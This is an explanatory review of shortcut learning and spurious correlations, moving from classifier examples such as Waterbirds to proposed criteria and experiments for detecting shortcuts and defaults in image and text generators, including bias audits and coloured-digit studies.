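# Shortcuts in Generative Models: What Counts as One and How to Find It

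## Generative models and the idea of a shortcut

A generative model is a neural network that learns from many examples, such as photographs or written text, and can then produce new examples of the same kind. Most familiar ones are conditional, meaning that they produce an image or a passage in response to a user's prompt. No prompt specifies every detail, so the model has to fill in the rest. If a user asks for a picture of a camel without mentioning the background, and nearly every camel in the training photographs stood in a desert, the new one probably will too.

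In machine learning, a model takes a *shortcut* when it relies on something that merely tends to accompany what matters for the task, such as the sand around a camel in a photograph. The idea comes from work on classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, where a shortcut eventually leads to wrong answers. Its meaning is much less clear for a model that generates pictures of camels instead of recognising them, because the two kinds of model learn differently.

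### How generative models work

A generative model is a learned probability distribution. The training data come from a distribution that nobody can write down. For images, that distribution gives a high probability to ordinary-looking photographs and almost none to television static. Training adjusts the network's parameters (often billions of numbers) to bring the model's distribution as close to the data distribution as possible. A conditional model in effect learns a distribution for each prompt, written P(output | prompt) and read as "the probability of this output, given this prompt".

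The usual measure of how close the model is to the data is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives in detail. Minimising it amounts to making the training examples as probable as possible under the model. The measure is asymmetric. If the data include some camels in snow and the model gives such pictures no probability, the divergence is infinite. So training pushes the model to give rare combinations some probability, though only about as much as their share of the data.

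Diffusion is the dominant method for generating images. As the tutorial *Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, training gradually adds random noise to real images until nothing recognisable remains, and a network learns to reverse the process, typically by predicting the added noise. Generation starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the procedure removes a little of it, and after many rounds an image emerges, rough layout first and detail later. (Stable Diffusion and similar models work on a compressed version of the image, which requires less computation.) A second network, the text encoder, turns each word or word fragment of the prompt into a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) describes cross-attention, the standard link between the two networks, in which the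 current state of the half-formed image determines how much weight each part of the prompt gets at each step. Most systems then strengthen the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance. The network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference.

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out the arithmetic. The probability of a whole text is a product of steps:

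P(text) = P(first token) × P(second | first) × P(third | first two) × …

At each step the network compresses the text so far into a single vector of thousands of numbers. Every token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and multiplying the two together gives that token a score. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the system draws a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Suppose that "he" and "she" are the only candidates after "The engineer said that", with scores of 2 and 1. The softmax gives "he" 73% and "she" 27%. Many systems also sharpen the probabilities before drawing, by dividing the scores by a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5 the same scores give "he" 88%, so the lean toward "he" grows even though the model hasn't changed. Training only raises the probability of text that people wrote. As Aboulalaâ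 points out, no term in the objective refers to the world, so a high probability means that a sentence is typical but not necessarily true.

Both methods involve *sampling*, which means drawing an output at random from the distribution. The randomness comes from a number generator that starts from an integer called a *seed*. The seed determines the initial noise in an image model and the choice of tokens in a language model. The same prompt, seed and settings normally give the same output, and changing the seed gives a new draw. One output therefore reveals very little about the distribution. Suppose a tenth of a model's camel images show the camel somewhere other than a desert. A set of ten images will still show only deserts about 35% of the time (0.9^10), and a viewer could easily conclude that the model always puts camels in deserts. With fifty images, the chance of seeing only deserts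 falls to about 0.5%.

The network computes many layers of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, between the prompt and the output. The context vector in a language model is one example. Unlike parameters, which are fixed after training, activations differ with every input. Researchers can record activations or alter them partway through the computation to see how the output changes, and have built tools such as sparse autoencoders to interpret them.

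### Birds and backgrounds

The standard example of a shortcut in a classifier comes from the Waterbirds dataset, introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). They built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds were placed on an ocean or a lake and 5% on a forest, while the proportions for landbirds were reversed. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds, so the background did not help to identify the bird.

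An ordinary image network classified every training picture correctly. On the test pictures it scored 97.3% on average, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The average is so high because Sagawa and colleagues weighted it by how common each combination was in training. The gap was wider in another run, which they stopped after a single pass through the training data. That network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst combination. Random guessing would have got about half of the pictures in that combination right, so a network that gets nearly all of them wrong must be classifying almost entirely by background.

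It could have done better. When they changed the objective, so that training minimised the loss on whichever combination was faring worst, a single pass brought the worst score up to 86.0%. The birds were recognisable enough, and ordinary training just hadn't pushed the network towards them. (The catch is that the new objective needs to know in advance which picture belongs to which combination.)

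The problem persists in newer networks. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, widely used models that learn to match images with captions, on Waterbirds. Without extra training, their average accuracy was 74.5% and 72.4% respectively, but on the worst combination of bird and background it was 51.3% and 50.9%, close to chance. The way these models encode a scene may partly explain this. When Zaazou and Thomas pasted random objects onto random backgrounds, the model's vector for the composite picture was close to the sum of its vectors for the object and the background alone. Information about the background therefore remains in the vector, available to whatever uses it next. Training the image encoder to give an object the same vector on many different backgrounds raised the worst score above 90%.

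### What makes it a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped many failures of this sort under one name. They define a shortcut as an unintended solution that does well on the training data and on new data of the same kind, but fails when conditions change. Its success on new data distinguishes it from memorisation. In their toy example, a network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, or counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Instead it used location, and it did no better than chance once the shapes were moved. They also describe a system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used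 how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

Shape is the right answer in the star-and-moon pictures only because people expect it to be. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) builds that expectation into a formal definition. A task maps input features to a target, and the *relevant* features are those that solve the task in the intended way. A correlation between the target and any other feature is *spurious*. A shortcut exists when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

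Finding a spurious correlation in the data does not establish that a model has learned a shortcut, because a shortcut is a property of the model. Whether a correlation is spurious also depends on the task. For somebody sorting the pictures by habitat, the water would be relevant and the bird would be the distraction. The strength of the correlation doesn't matter. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that is not predictive of the label, but Steinmann and colleagues object that this leaves out perfect correlations. If every waterbird in the data were on water, the water would predict the label perfectly and would still be the wrong feature to use.

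Steinmann and colleagues also divide spurious correlations by origin. Some are *world-induced*: waterbirds do spend more time on water, and an ideal sample of the world would contain the same pattern. Others are *sampling-induced*, products of how somebody collected the data. If all the waterbird pictures came from one photographer who signs their work, the signature would predict the label, though no such link exists in nature. The distinction can blur in practice. Steinmann and colleagues list the Waterbirds dataset itself as world-induced, even though its makers chose the figure of 95%. The distinction still matters because more careful collection would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water.

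### Why training favours easy cues

A classifier's training data contain images and labels but no explanation of why each label is correct. Ordinary training minimises the average error, and on Waterbirds the rule "water means waterbird" is right 95% of the time before the network has learned anything about beaks or feet. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) describe how, once the network can classify most examples by their background, the loss on those examples flattens out and the signal that would have pushed it to learn about birds fades. A large network can then memorise the few remaining exceptions. This fits the Waterbirds result, where the network scored perfectly on the training data but did poorly on new exceptions.

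Geirhos and colleagues argue that which cue is easy to learn depends on the combination of the network's architecture, the data, the loss function and the optimisation method, and that the standard methods favour simple functions. Noise matters too. If the birds are small or blurred and the lakes are not, the background may be the better predictor in that dataset. However, Steinmann and colleagues cite work in which networks picked up shortcuts that were no simpler to learn than the intended features.

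### Why the idea does not carry over directly

Most of that explanation fails for a generator. A classifier can rely on the water alone because that is enough to produce the label, but a model that has to produce the whole picture can't leave out the bird. Li and colleagues turned generators into classifiers. They trained a diffusion model to produce images for each label, then gave it a test photograph and checked which label made that photograph most probable. On Waterbirds this scored 79.4% on the worst combination of bird and background, against 32.2% for an ordinary classifier. Both were trained from scratch, whereas the network in the 2019 experiments had already been trained on other images, which probably explains why 32.2% is so far below 60.0%. The two networks differed in architecture as well as objective, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the objective. But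 after testing several explanations, Li and colleagues credit the objective, which forces the model to learn every feature of the image.

A generator has to learn every feature of its training images, including the water behind a waterbird. Its training rewards it for learning where waterbirds usually appear, although relying on that association would be a fault in a classifier. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to what actually appeared. Measured on the backgrounds alone in the Waterbirds training set, a model that puts 95% of its waterbirds on water has an average loss of about 0.20, while a model that divides them evenly between water and land has a much worse loss of 0.69.

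A generative model's output also has no single correct answer to compare it with. When the classifier calls a gull in a forest a landbird, the error is visible because the picture has a correct label. If someone asks an image model for a waterbird, a gull on a lake is an acceptable result. A hundred such pictures would be acceptable too, unless there is some reason to expect a different mix of images, and the data alone don't supply one. Deployed systems are even harder to judge, because guidance, temperature and later tuning to people's preferences all shift the output away from the distribution the model first learned.

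Steinmann and colleagues therefore list shortcuts in generative models among the field's open challenges. They note that the usual remedies, which change the dataset or the training, don't transfer directly to large models already trained on text and images scraped from the web. They cite image models that depict poverty only with dark-skinned people, even when the prompt asks for something else. This mismatch between prompt and image is about the closest equivalent to a wrong answer in a generative model.

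## What counts as a shortcut in a generator

If a prompt asks for a camel in snow and the model draws sand, the model has made a mistake. It is harder to say whether a model is wrong to draw camels on sand whenever the prompt doesn't specify a background. Some researchers treat this as the same kind of fault, while others consider it a reasonable guess. The question is hard partly because "spurious" has several meanings, even in work on classifiers.

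### What researchers mean by "spurious"

Statisticians call a correlation spurious if neither variable causes the other, for instance because both depend on a third. Machine learning researchers mostly use the word differently. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on the subject, and only 12 (4%) defined the term by causation. In the others, the objection to a correlation was mostly its effects in practice, and Bell and Wang sorted those objections into four "frames".

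The most common frame, used in 44% of the papers, was generalizability, the idea that a model should rely only on correlations that will hold on new data. Relevance, the idea that a model should use only what matters to the task, appeared in 36%. Harmfulness appeared in 28%, and human-likeness, the idea that a model should use the cues a person would use, appeared in 18%. The figures overlap because one paper can use several frames.

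None of the frames settles whether drawing a camel in a desert is a shortcut. Sand is irrelevant if the task is to draw a camel, but arguably relevant if the task is to produce a believable photograph of one. A human illustrator would probably draw sand too. The sand harms nobody, but the same habit can be harmful when a model draws nurses as women and chief executives as men, an example from Bell and Wang. On generalizability, they point out that no correlation holds in every setting, so researchers have to choose the settings that matter. For a generator those settings are prompts, and "a camel in snow" is an obvious one to try.

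The frames give reasons for objecting to a correlation, but auditors also need something to measure. The literature suggests four candidates: association, excess over a reference, failure to separate, and internal binding. In the formulas below, c is the concept in the prompt, such as a camel, and a is an attribute the prompt leaves open, such as a desert background.

### Association

The loosest criterion covers any attribute that becomes more common when the prompt asks for the concept:

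P(a | c) > P(a)

P(a | c) is the share of outputs with the attribute when the prompt names the concept, and P(a) is the share across a broad set of prompts. If 2% of a model's pictures show a desert but 96% of its camel pictures do, the criterion is easily met.

Nearly every concept would meet this criterion for some attribute. *GRADE* (2024), which measures how varied image models' outputs are, found at least one "default behavior" for almost every concept. A generator also needs some associations to work well.

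Looking for associations also misses a common fault. Suppose a model draws every person as white, whatever the prompt. Then P(white | engineer) equals P(white), so there is no association. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, check for this fault by comparing a model's images for paired prompts, such as "rich" and "poor", with real-world statistics. They call the fault ignorance if the model draws too many white people for both words, and discrimination if it draws too many for "rich" and too few for "poor". On their scale from 0 (pure ignorance) to 1 (pure discrimination), eight image models, none newer than 2024, scored between 0.62 and 0.66.

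### Excess over a reference

A stricter criterion compares the model's rate with a rate from somewhere else:

P_model(a | c) > P_ref(a | c)

Whether a skew in a generator's output counts as a shortcut may depend on whether the output is compared with the training data, real-world statistics or a chosen target. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women, although women made up 25% of the training examples. Men were overrepresented by about 15 percentage points relative to the training data and about 40 points relative to an even split.

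An excess can appear without any change in what the model has learned, since lowering a language model's temperature is enough to produce one.

Conversely, a model that exactly copies a dataset has no excess over it, however lopsided the dataset is. Much of what generators do by default is close to copying. In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) scored how strongly each attribute dominated a model's default pictures and its training images, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85. Birds in flight were an exception, because they were fairly common in the training images but the model rarely drew them unless the prompt specified flight.

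### Failure to separate

Neither comparison involves asking the model for something different. An override test does. Let a′ be an alternative to the usual attribute, such as snow instead of desert. The concept and its usual attribute are hard to separate if this probability is low:

P(c and a′ in the output | the prompt asks for c with a′)

Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in Diffusion Models and How to Fix Them*, take this approach, defining spuriousness in a generator by whether it can combine attributes faithfully. Their longer paper, *CoInD* (2025), works this out for pictures of coloured digits. Given an image, the probabilities that the model assigns to digits and colours should be independent:

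P(digit, colour | image) = P(digit | image) × P(colour | image)

If that holds, the model's separate predictions for "4" and for "cyan" can be added together, minus its prediction for no prompt at all, to produce a cyan 4. The researchers measure success with a conformity score, the share of generated images in which separate classifiers recognise every requested attribute. (The score drops sharply when the training data leave out some combinations.)

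The formula assumes that digit and colour vary independently in the world, and that any link between them comes from how the data was collected. This is reasonable for coloured digits. But camels and deserts are not independent, so the formula would count a model as faulty for accurately reproducing the link between them. The underlying definition doesn't need the assumption, because a user who asks for a camel in snow wants one regardless of how rare they are.

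Teotia and colleagues measured defaults and overrides side by side, which makes *DIMCIM* the closest published match to the distinction between a default and a shortcut. They had a language model write 930 prompts about 30 everyday objects, such as "A table in a living room", and then add one attribute at a time to get 14,641 more specific prompts, such as "A metal table in a living room". A vision-language model scored every picture for each material, colour and so on. An attribute's score is its average across the pictures minus the average for its rivals:

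S(a) = mean score for a − mean score for the other attributes of the same type

S(a) shows what the model does by default when the prompt is open, and whether it can produce the attribute when the prompt names it. By default, tables were wooden and aeroplanes were mostly passenger jets, but the models could draw glass tables and military aircraft on request. Some other requests failed. For example, FLUX.1-dev, an image model with 12 billion parameters, struggled to put a boat on land.

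The two properties can even move in opposite directions. When the researchers raised one model's guidance setting from 2.0 to 7.5, its defaults became narrower, with diversity falling from 0.839 to 0.802, but also easier to override, with the average score for requested attributes rising from 0.261 to 0.315.

Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025), in *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, define a conflict that explains many cases where a prompt fails to override a learned link. Concept A contextually contradicts concept B if the model has linked A to a third concept, C, that is incompatible with B. For example, models link butterflies to flowers, so the prompt "A butterfly is in a bee's hive" often produces a butterfly on a flower. They compare this to the shortcuts classifiers learn. On a scale from 20 to 100, FLUX.1-dev scored 93 for matching simple, ordinary prompts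 and 57 on forty prompts chosen for this kind of conflict. The conflicting prompts are probably harder in other ways too, so the learned links may not account for the whole gap.

An override can fail for reasons unrelated to the concept. Every model that Teotia and colleagues tested drew pillows when asked for a bed without pillows, because image models handle negation badly. One model drew birds with closed wings when the prompt didn't mention wings, but struggled when the prompt asked for closed wings. That model could draw birds without open wings, so the wording of the prompt must have caused the problem.

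A successful override can also have side effects. For "tennis player", one model in Luo and colleagues' tests drew women in 51% of its pictures. When they added "South Asian" to the prompt, the share of women fell to 22%. Checking only whether the players looked South Asian would have missed this.

### Internal binding

The remaining criterion concerns the cause of the attribute inside the network. Let h_c be an activation that represents the concept. Binding exists if turning it up makes the attribute more likely while the prompt stays the same:

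P(a | prompt, do(h_c high)) > P(a | prompt, do(h_c low))

The word "do" means that a researcher sets the activation instead of waiting for it to take that value. This criterion is the most similar to the classifier definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, under which a shortcut exists only if the model relies on the correlation.

Observation alone gives weaker evidence. Huberman and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture each word of the prompt influenced. In "a howling wolf", the word "howling" influenced the wolf's mouth and also a moon that wasn't in the prompt. In "a woman writing with a dart", both "writing" and "dart" influenced the area around the hand, but "writing" dominated and the pen stayed in the picture. These maps don't establish that the moon would disappear if someone cut the link between it and "howling".

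Another of their experiments is closer to an intervention, although it changes the prompt rather than an activation. Given "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the model generated a night sky with a moon in the first few steps and kept it. When they started with a prompt for a dog and a bird and switched to the wolf and the bat partway through, the scene stayed in daylight and the right animals appeared, so the words for the animals had evidently caused the night sky in the first image.

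Internal binding has two weaknesses as a definition. First, a harmless default must also have a cause inside the network, so the criterion will count it as a shortcut too. Second, the result depends on finding an activation that represents the concept alone. If the supposed camel feature represents camels in deserts, turning it up will produce sand because the feature already includes the desert.

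### Three camel generators

An invented example shows how the criteria differ. Suppose two generators were trained on data in which 90% of the camels stood in deserts. Each now puts 96 of 100 camels in a desert when the prompt leaves the background open, and deserts appear in 2% of each generator's pictures overall. When asked for a camel in snow, the "flexible" generator succeeds 98% of the time and the "rigid" one 55%.

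Association and excess can't distinguish the two generators, because both measures use only open prompts. The override test can, and the difference between 98 and 55 out of a hundred pictures is far too large to be luck. The test still needs a control, such as horses in snow. If the rigid generator succeeds with horses 97% of the time, its problem is specific to camels, but if it succeeds only 57% of the time, it is bad at drawing snow. If the 45 failures were camels on sand, they would point to a link with deserts, while snowfields without a camel would suggest some other problem.

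A third generator, the distorting generator, puts the camel in snow every time but draws it badly, with legs that merge into the drifts. Whether it passes depends on how well the camel has to be drawn. If the same model draws camels well on sand, its ability to draw the animal's shape depends on the setting. A yes-or-no test will miss this, but measuring quality separately in both settings would catch it. Some bias research already compares image quality between groups of people. Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, found that two of the 36 papers they reviewed counted a difference in image quality between genders as a form of bias.

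Finally, suppose researchers amplify the camel feature in all three models while the prompt asks for "an animal outdoors", and the share of images with a desert rises from 5% to 80% in each.

| Criterion | Flexible | Rigid | Distorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association (96% against 2%) | Met | Met | Met |
| Excess over the training data | 6 points | 6 points | 6 points |
| Failure to separate camel and desert | Not met | Met | Depends on the standard for a camel |
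| Internal binding, open prompt | Met | Met | Met |

So internal binding doesn't distinguish the models either, at least on an open prompt. It could distinguish them if the researchers repeated the intervention on the prompt "an animal in snow". Turning up the camel feature might then add sand to 3% of the flexible generator's pictures and 40% of the rigid one's.

The link can also run the other way, as when a prompt for an empty desert produces a camel. Suppose the training data contain 48,000 desert pictures and 1,000 camel pictures, 960 of them set in deserts. Then 96% of camel pictures show a desert, but only 2% of desert pictures show a camel. If camels appear in 30 of 100 images generated for "an empty desert", the model has greatly exaggerated a weak link and also failed to follow the prompt. But image models handle negation badly, so the word "empty" may be the problem, and a careful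 audit would also try "a desert" and "an empty beach". Testing whether camel prompts produce deserts reveals little about whether desert prompts produce camels, so each direction needs its own test.

### Hard cases

Some correlations are true of the world. Most nurses are women, as Bell and Wang note, so a model that draws mostly female nurses may show no excess over employment statistics and may draw a male nurse whenever asked. Such a model has no fault by those two criteria, but someone who thinks pictures should not reinforce the pattern will still object. Measuring the model can't settle that objection, because it rests on a view about what pictures ought to show.

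A vague prompt forces a model to add details that nobody requested. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, give the example of "a man counting money in a car", for which a model has to choose a currency and which side to put the steering wheel on. A single picture can't be evidence of a shortcut, since the wheel has to go somewhere. A hundred pictures with the wheel always on the left would be evidence of a default, and if the model failed to draw right-hand-drive cars on request, that would suggest a shortcut.

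Suppose a model often draws women in dresses and often puts kitchens behind them. Many people would find the kitchens more objectionable, but the four criteria don't distinguish them: both can be associations, both can exceed a reference, and the model may or may not draw a woman in overalls or in a garage when asked. Treating clothing as relevant because it belongs to the person, and a kitchen as irrelevant because it is background, is mostly a habit from image classification, where researchers usually count the background as irrelevant. A better reason to separate the two is that a kitchen suggests a role in life, while clothing is one of the conventional ways a picture shows that someone is a woman. Even that doesn't fully excuse the dresses, because Wan and colleagues list research that treats ties on men and handbags on women as stereotypes.

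Style is even harder to judge. A model asked for a medieval market may imitate an illuminated manuscript. Surviving pictures from the period look like that, so the model may well be matching its data. World statistics can't settle the question, because real markets had no drawing style. It is also unclear from the prompt whether the user wanted the period or the look of its art. The only practical test is to ask for a photograph of the same scene, but such requests can fail. Huberman and colleagues found that FLUX.1-dev, which usually produces realistic pictures, often drew unlikely scenes, such as a kangaroo delivering mail on a bicycle, as cartoons, even when prompted for photorealism.

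### The broad view and the narrow view

On the broad view, any association that the user didn't request counts as a shortcut. Kasaei and Rohban (2025) put this most strongly in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*. They call it a hallucination when a picture contains an object, attribute or relation that the prompt doesn't imply, such as a rider when the prompt is "a horse" or a tall white cake when it is "a wedding cake". They argue that ordinary evaluations check whether the requested things are present and overlook whatever the model has added.

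The best argument for the broad view is that defaults affect everyone who leaves a prompt open. Someone who asks for a picture of a doctor and gets a man in a white coat may never notice that there was a choice. Smith and colleagues object that correcting a model through prompts makes users responsible for fairness and leaves the model's associations unchanged. They also cite user studies in which skewed pictures changed people's beliefs about how common different groups are, an effect a model could have even if it passed every override test.

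The narrow view counts an association as a shortcut only if the user can't undo it. Its supporters can argue that a generator must fill the gaps somehow, and that learned associations are usually the best material available. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) similarly argues that removing every such correlation from language training data would deprive a model of useful fallback knowledge, such as that a person is happy when receiving a gift. Huberman and colleagues, who set out to fix combinations that generators get wrong, also say these associations are often helpful. The narrow view also stays close to the original idea of a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier's shortcut as something that works until conditions change, as they do for a generator when a user asks for a camel in snow.

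Each view has a problem with its boundary. The formal definition in Kasaei and Rohban applies to a single image, although their examples describe what a model "consistently" or "always" does. Taken literally, the definition would count the ground under a camel's feet as a shortcut. Under the narrow view, what counts as a shortcut depends on how hard somebody tries to separate the combination. Feeding FLUX.1-dev different prompts at different steps, as with the wolf and the bat, raised its score on the conflicting prompts from 57 to 66 without retraining. Some combinations that seemed inseparable could therefore be separated, though not by ordinary prompting.

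The narrow view is more useful for defining a shortcut, mainly because defaults and overrides can change in opposite directions. The guidance experiment in *DIMCIM* made one worse and the other better, and using a single word for both would hide that. The broad view is still right about harm, since a default can do more damage than a shortcut if millions of people see it.

### The working definition

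From here on, a generator has learned a *shortcut* when its binding between a concept and an attribute persists even though an ordinary prompt asks for a different attribute. The test is a comparison with other concepts, written k, that are about as easy to draw:

P(c and a′ | prompt asks for c with a′) < P(k and a′ | prompt asks for k with a′)

The failures should also tend to show the old attribute, a. A model meets both conditions if it keeps camels on sand when the prompt asks for snow, but moves horses to the snow. Shortcuts are a matter of degree, and a loss of quality under override counts as a weaker form of shortcut. Evidence from inside the network can help explain why an override fails, but an internal link alone isn't enough to establish a shortcut. If an attribute dominates only when the prompt leaves it open, it is a *default*, whether or not it is harmful. The same test works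 for text. A language model that writes "he" for most engineers has a default, and if it keeps doing so in a story about a female engineer, it may have a shortcut.

There is no generally agreed definition of a shortcut in a generator. Gaudi and colleagues use a similar definition to the one here, while Kasaei and Rohban would count far more things as shortcuts. Papers can also use the same word differently. *FAIntbench* (2024), an earlier benchmark for bias, uses "hallucination" for pictures that contradict the prompt, such as an East Asian couple when the prompt specified a white wife. Kasaei and Rohban explicitly exclude such errors and use the word only for details the prompt left open.

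## Experiments with correlations planted in the training data

It is hard to say how wrong a model's link between camels and deserts is, because nobody knows what share of camels an ideal collection of pictures would show in deserts. Researchers can avoid this problem by making the data themselves. Handwritten digits, for example, have no natural colour, so if researchers colour them by computer, any link between 4 and cyan in a model's pictures must come from how they assigned the colours or from the training. They can also strengthen or weaken the link, leave out some combinations of digit and colour, and train otherwise identical models on each version of the data.

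### Coloured digits

Gaudi and colleagues, who define spuriousness by whether a model can combine attributes, ran such an experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ten digits in ten colours make 100 combinations, and they built three training sets from them:

- In the equal set, every digit appears in every colour equally often.
- In the unequal set, all 100 combinations appear, but each digit has two favoured colours. About a quarter of the 4s have one of them and a quarter the other, while the remaining eight colours get about 6% each.
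- In the incomplete set, each digit appears only in its favoured colours (two for most digits, one for the 9), so 81 of the 100 combinations never occur.

They trained a small diffusion model on each set. Each model takes a digit label and a colour label instead of a text prompt. They sometimes blanked out one or both labels, so the same network also learned to predict the noise given only the digit, only the colour, or neither.

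That gives two ways to generate a cyan 4. Joint sampling supplies both labels at once. At every denoising step, composition adds the separate predictions for "4" and "cyan" and subtracts the prediction made with no labels. The result matches the joint prediction only if the model treats digit and colour as independent.

To calculate the conformity score (the share of pictures with both requested attributes), Gaudi and colleagues trained a classifier on all 100 combinations. On real images it recognised every colour and 98.9% of the digits. They also measured directly whether a model treats digit and colour as independent. A model's error in predicting noise shows how well each label fits an image, and from these errors they calculated the probability the model assigns to each digit, colour and pair. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the probabilities for pairs are from the product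 of the separate ones, and is zero if the two attributes are independent.

| Training set | Joint samples correct | Composed samples correct | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 99.98% | 98.15% | 0.16 |
| Unequal | 99.98% | 86.10% | 0.30 |
| Incomplete (unseen combinations only) | 33.14% | 7.40% | 2.75 |

(The divergence normally can't exceed 1, so the researchers must have used some other scale, and only the comparison between rows is informative.)

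The second row matters most for auditing. A direct request for any combination almost always works, so the model would pass an ordinary override test. But when the same request arrives in two parts, it fails about one time in seven. The reason lies in what the model learns for "4" alone, which is a mixture of 4s in all colours:

P(image | 4) = sum over colours of P(image | 4, colour) × P_train(colour | 4)

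The last term comes from the skewed training set, so what the model has learned about the digit 4 includes a bias toward two colours. This bias interferes when the request also specifies cyan.

The preference also shows up when the request is just for a 4. Gaudi and colleagues measured the colour entropy of those pictures as 1.71 bits, roughly equivalent to three equally common colours. The training set's proportions give 3 bits, equivalent to eight equally common colours, so the model seems to have exaggerated the skew, though the sampling settings may account for some of that. Under the working definition this is a default, not a shortcut, because a plain request overrides it. It still causes problems when users combine or exclude concepts separately. When the request excluded certain colours, pictures from the model trained on the equal set met the request 99.30% of the time, compared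 with 81.61% for the model trained on the unequal set.

With the incomplete set even direct requests mostly fail. A simpler example from the same paper shows why composition does so badly there. Imagine four clusters of points at the corners of a square, and a model that trains on only three of them: (−1, −1), (−1, +1) and (+1, −1). The request is for the fourth corner, (+1, +1). The only training points with +1 as their first coordinate are at (+1, −1), and the only ones with +1 as their second are at (−1, +1). Composition puts the new points somewhere between those two clusters, near the middle of the square. If the model had to treat the coordinates as independent, it could work out the right centre from the clusters it knows:

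(+1, −1) + (−1, +1) − (−1, −1) = (+1, +1)

The paper's method, CoInD, adds a penalty during training whenever the joint and composed predictions differ. This raised the score for composition from 86.10% to 99.95% on the unequal set and from 7.40% to 52.38% on the incomplete one. The 52.38% is an average over very uneven results, with some unseen combinations above 90% and others near zero. If the penalty is too strong, the model ignores its labels altogether. Such a model satisfies independence perfectly but is useless, so a low divergence does not guarantee a good model.

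The evidence conflicts on whether training a separate model for each attribute works better than training a single model. In the digit experiments, separate models composed slightly better than a single ordinary model on the incomplete set (10.85% against 7.40%) and slightly worse on the unequal set. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) reports that separate models compose less effectively than a single one.

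Gaudi and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, on photographs of celebrities from which they had removed all the smiling men. A direct prompt for a smiling male celebrity then worked 56.57% of the time, compared with 14.19% for composing "smiling" with "male". Some of the composed images had the thin eyebrows common in the women's photographs. With the penalty, the success rate for composition rose to 49.15%. The original model had surely seen plenty of smiling men, so the low scores probably reflect damage from the fine-tuning more than an inability to generate a new combination.

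### Rare combinations and guidance

Real datasets are more like the unequal set than the incomplete one, since most combinations occur at least occasionally. The textbook remedy is to give each training example a weight:

w = P(label) / P(label | attribute)

The weight is large for unusual combinations, so the model learns as if label and attribute were independent. But this usually means training again from scratch. In November 2026, Sakurai and Yamanishi, in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026), proposed fine-tuning the existing model towards a corrected target instead:

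target = old prediction + w × (true noise − old prediction)

The method is "doubly robust", a term from statistics, because it needs only the old prediction or the weights to be accurate. If the old prediction is accurate, the difference in brackets averages out to zero, so bad weights do no harm. When the old prediction is poor, the correction is still in the right direction as long as the weights are accurate.

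This test uses points instead of pictures. In one dataset, the label and the attribute together determine where a cluster of points lies on a plane. In the other, they determine the shape of a spiral in ten dimensions. Each model had to generate points for combinations of label and attribute that were extremely rare in training. The figures below are median distances between the generated points and the true ones, so lower is better.

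| Method | Clusters | Spiral |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.734 | 4.785 |
| Ordinary model with guidance | 1.555 | 4.080 |
| Retrained with weights | 0.698 | 3.770 |
| Fine-tuned with the correction | 0.719 | 3.661 |

Fine-tuning did about as well as retraining, though on the clusters the ordinary model was already good and neither method improved it much. Surprisingly, guidance doubled the error on the clusters, even though it exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes and so might be expected to help with unusual requests. Sakurai and Yamanishi attribute this to stronger guidance pulling samples toward the dense regions of the training data, and so toward common combinations.

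On the spiral, however, guidance helped. The experiment compared only one strength of guidance with none, so it can't show how the effect grows with strength. In *DIMCIM*, raising the guidance of a text-to-image model made its defaults narrower but easier to override, so guidance probably does pull toward common combinations, though this may not always be its stronger effect. The correction hasn't been tested on images. It also assumes that every combination occurs occasionally, so it couldn't help with the 81 that are missing from the incomplete digit set.

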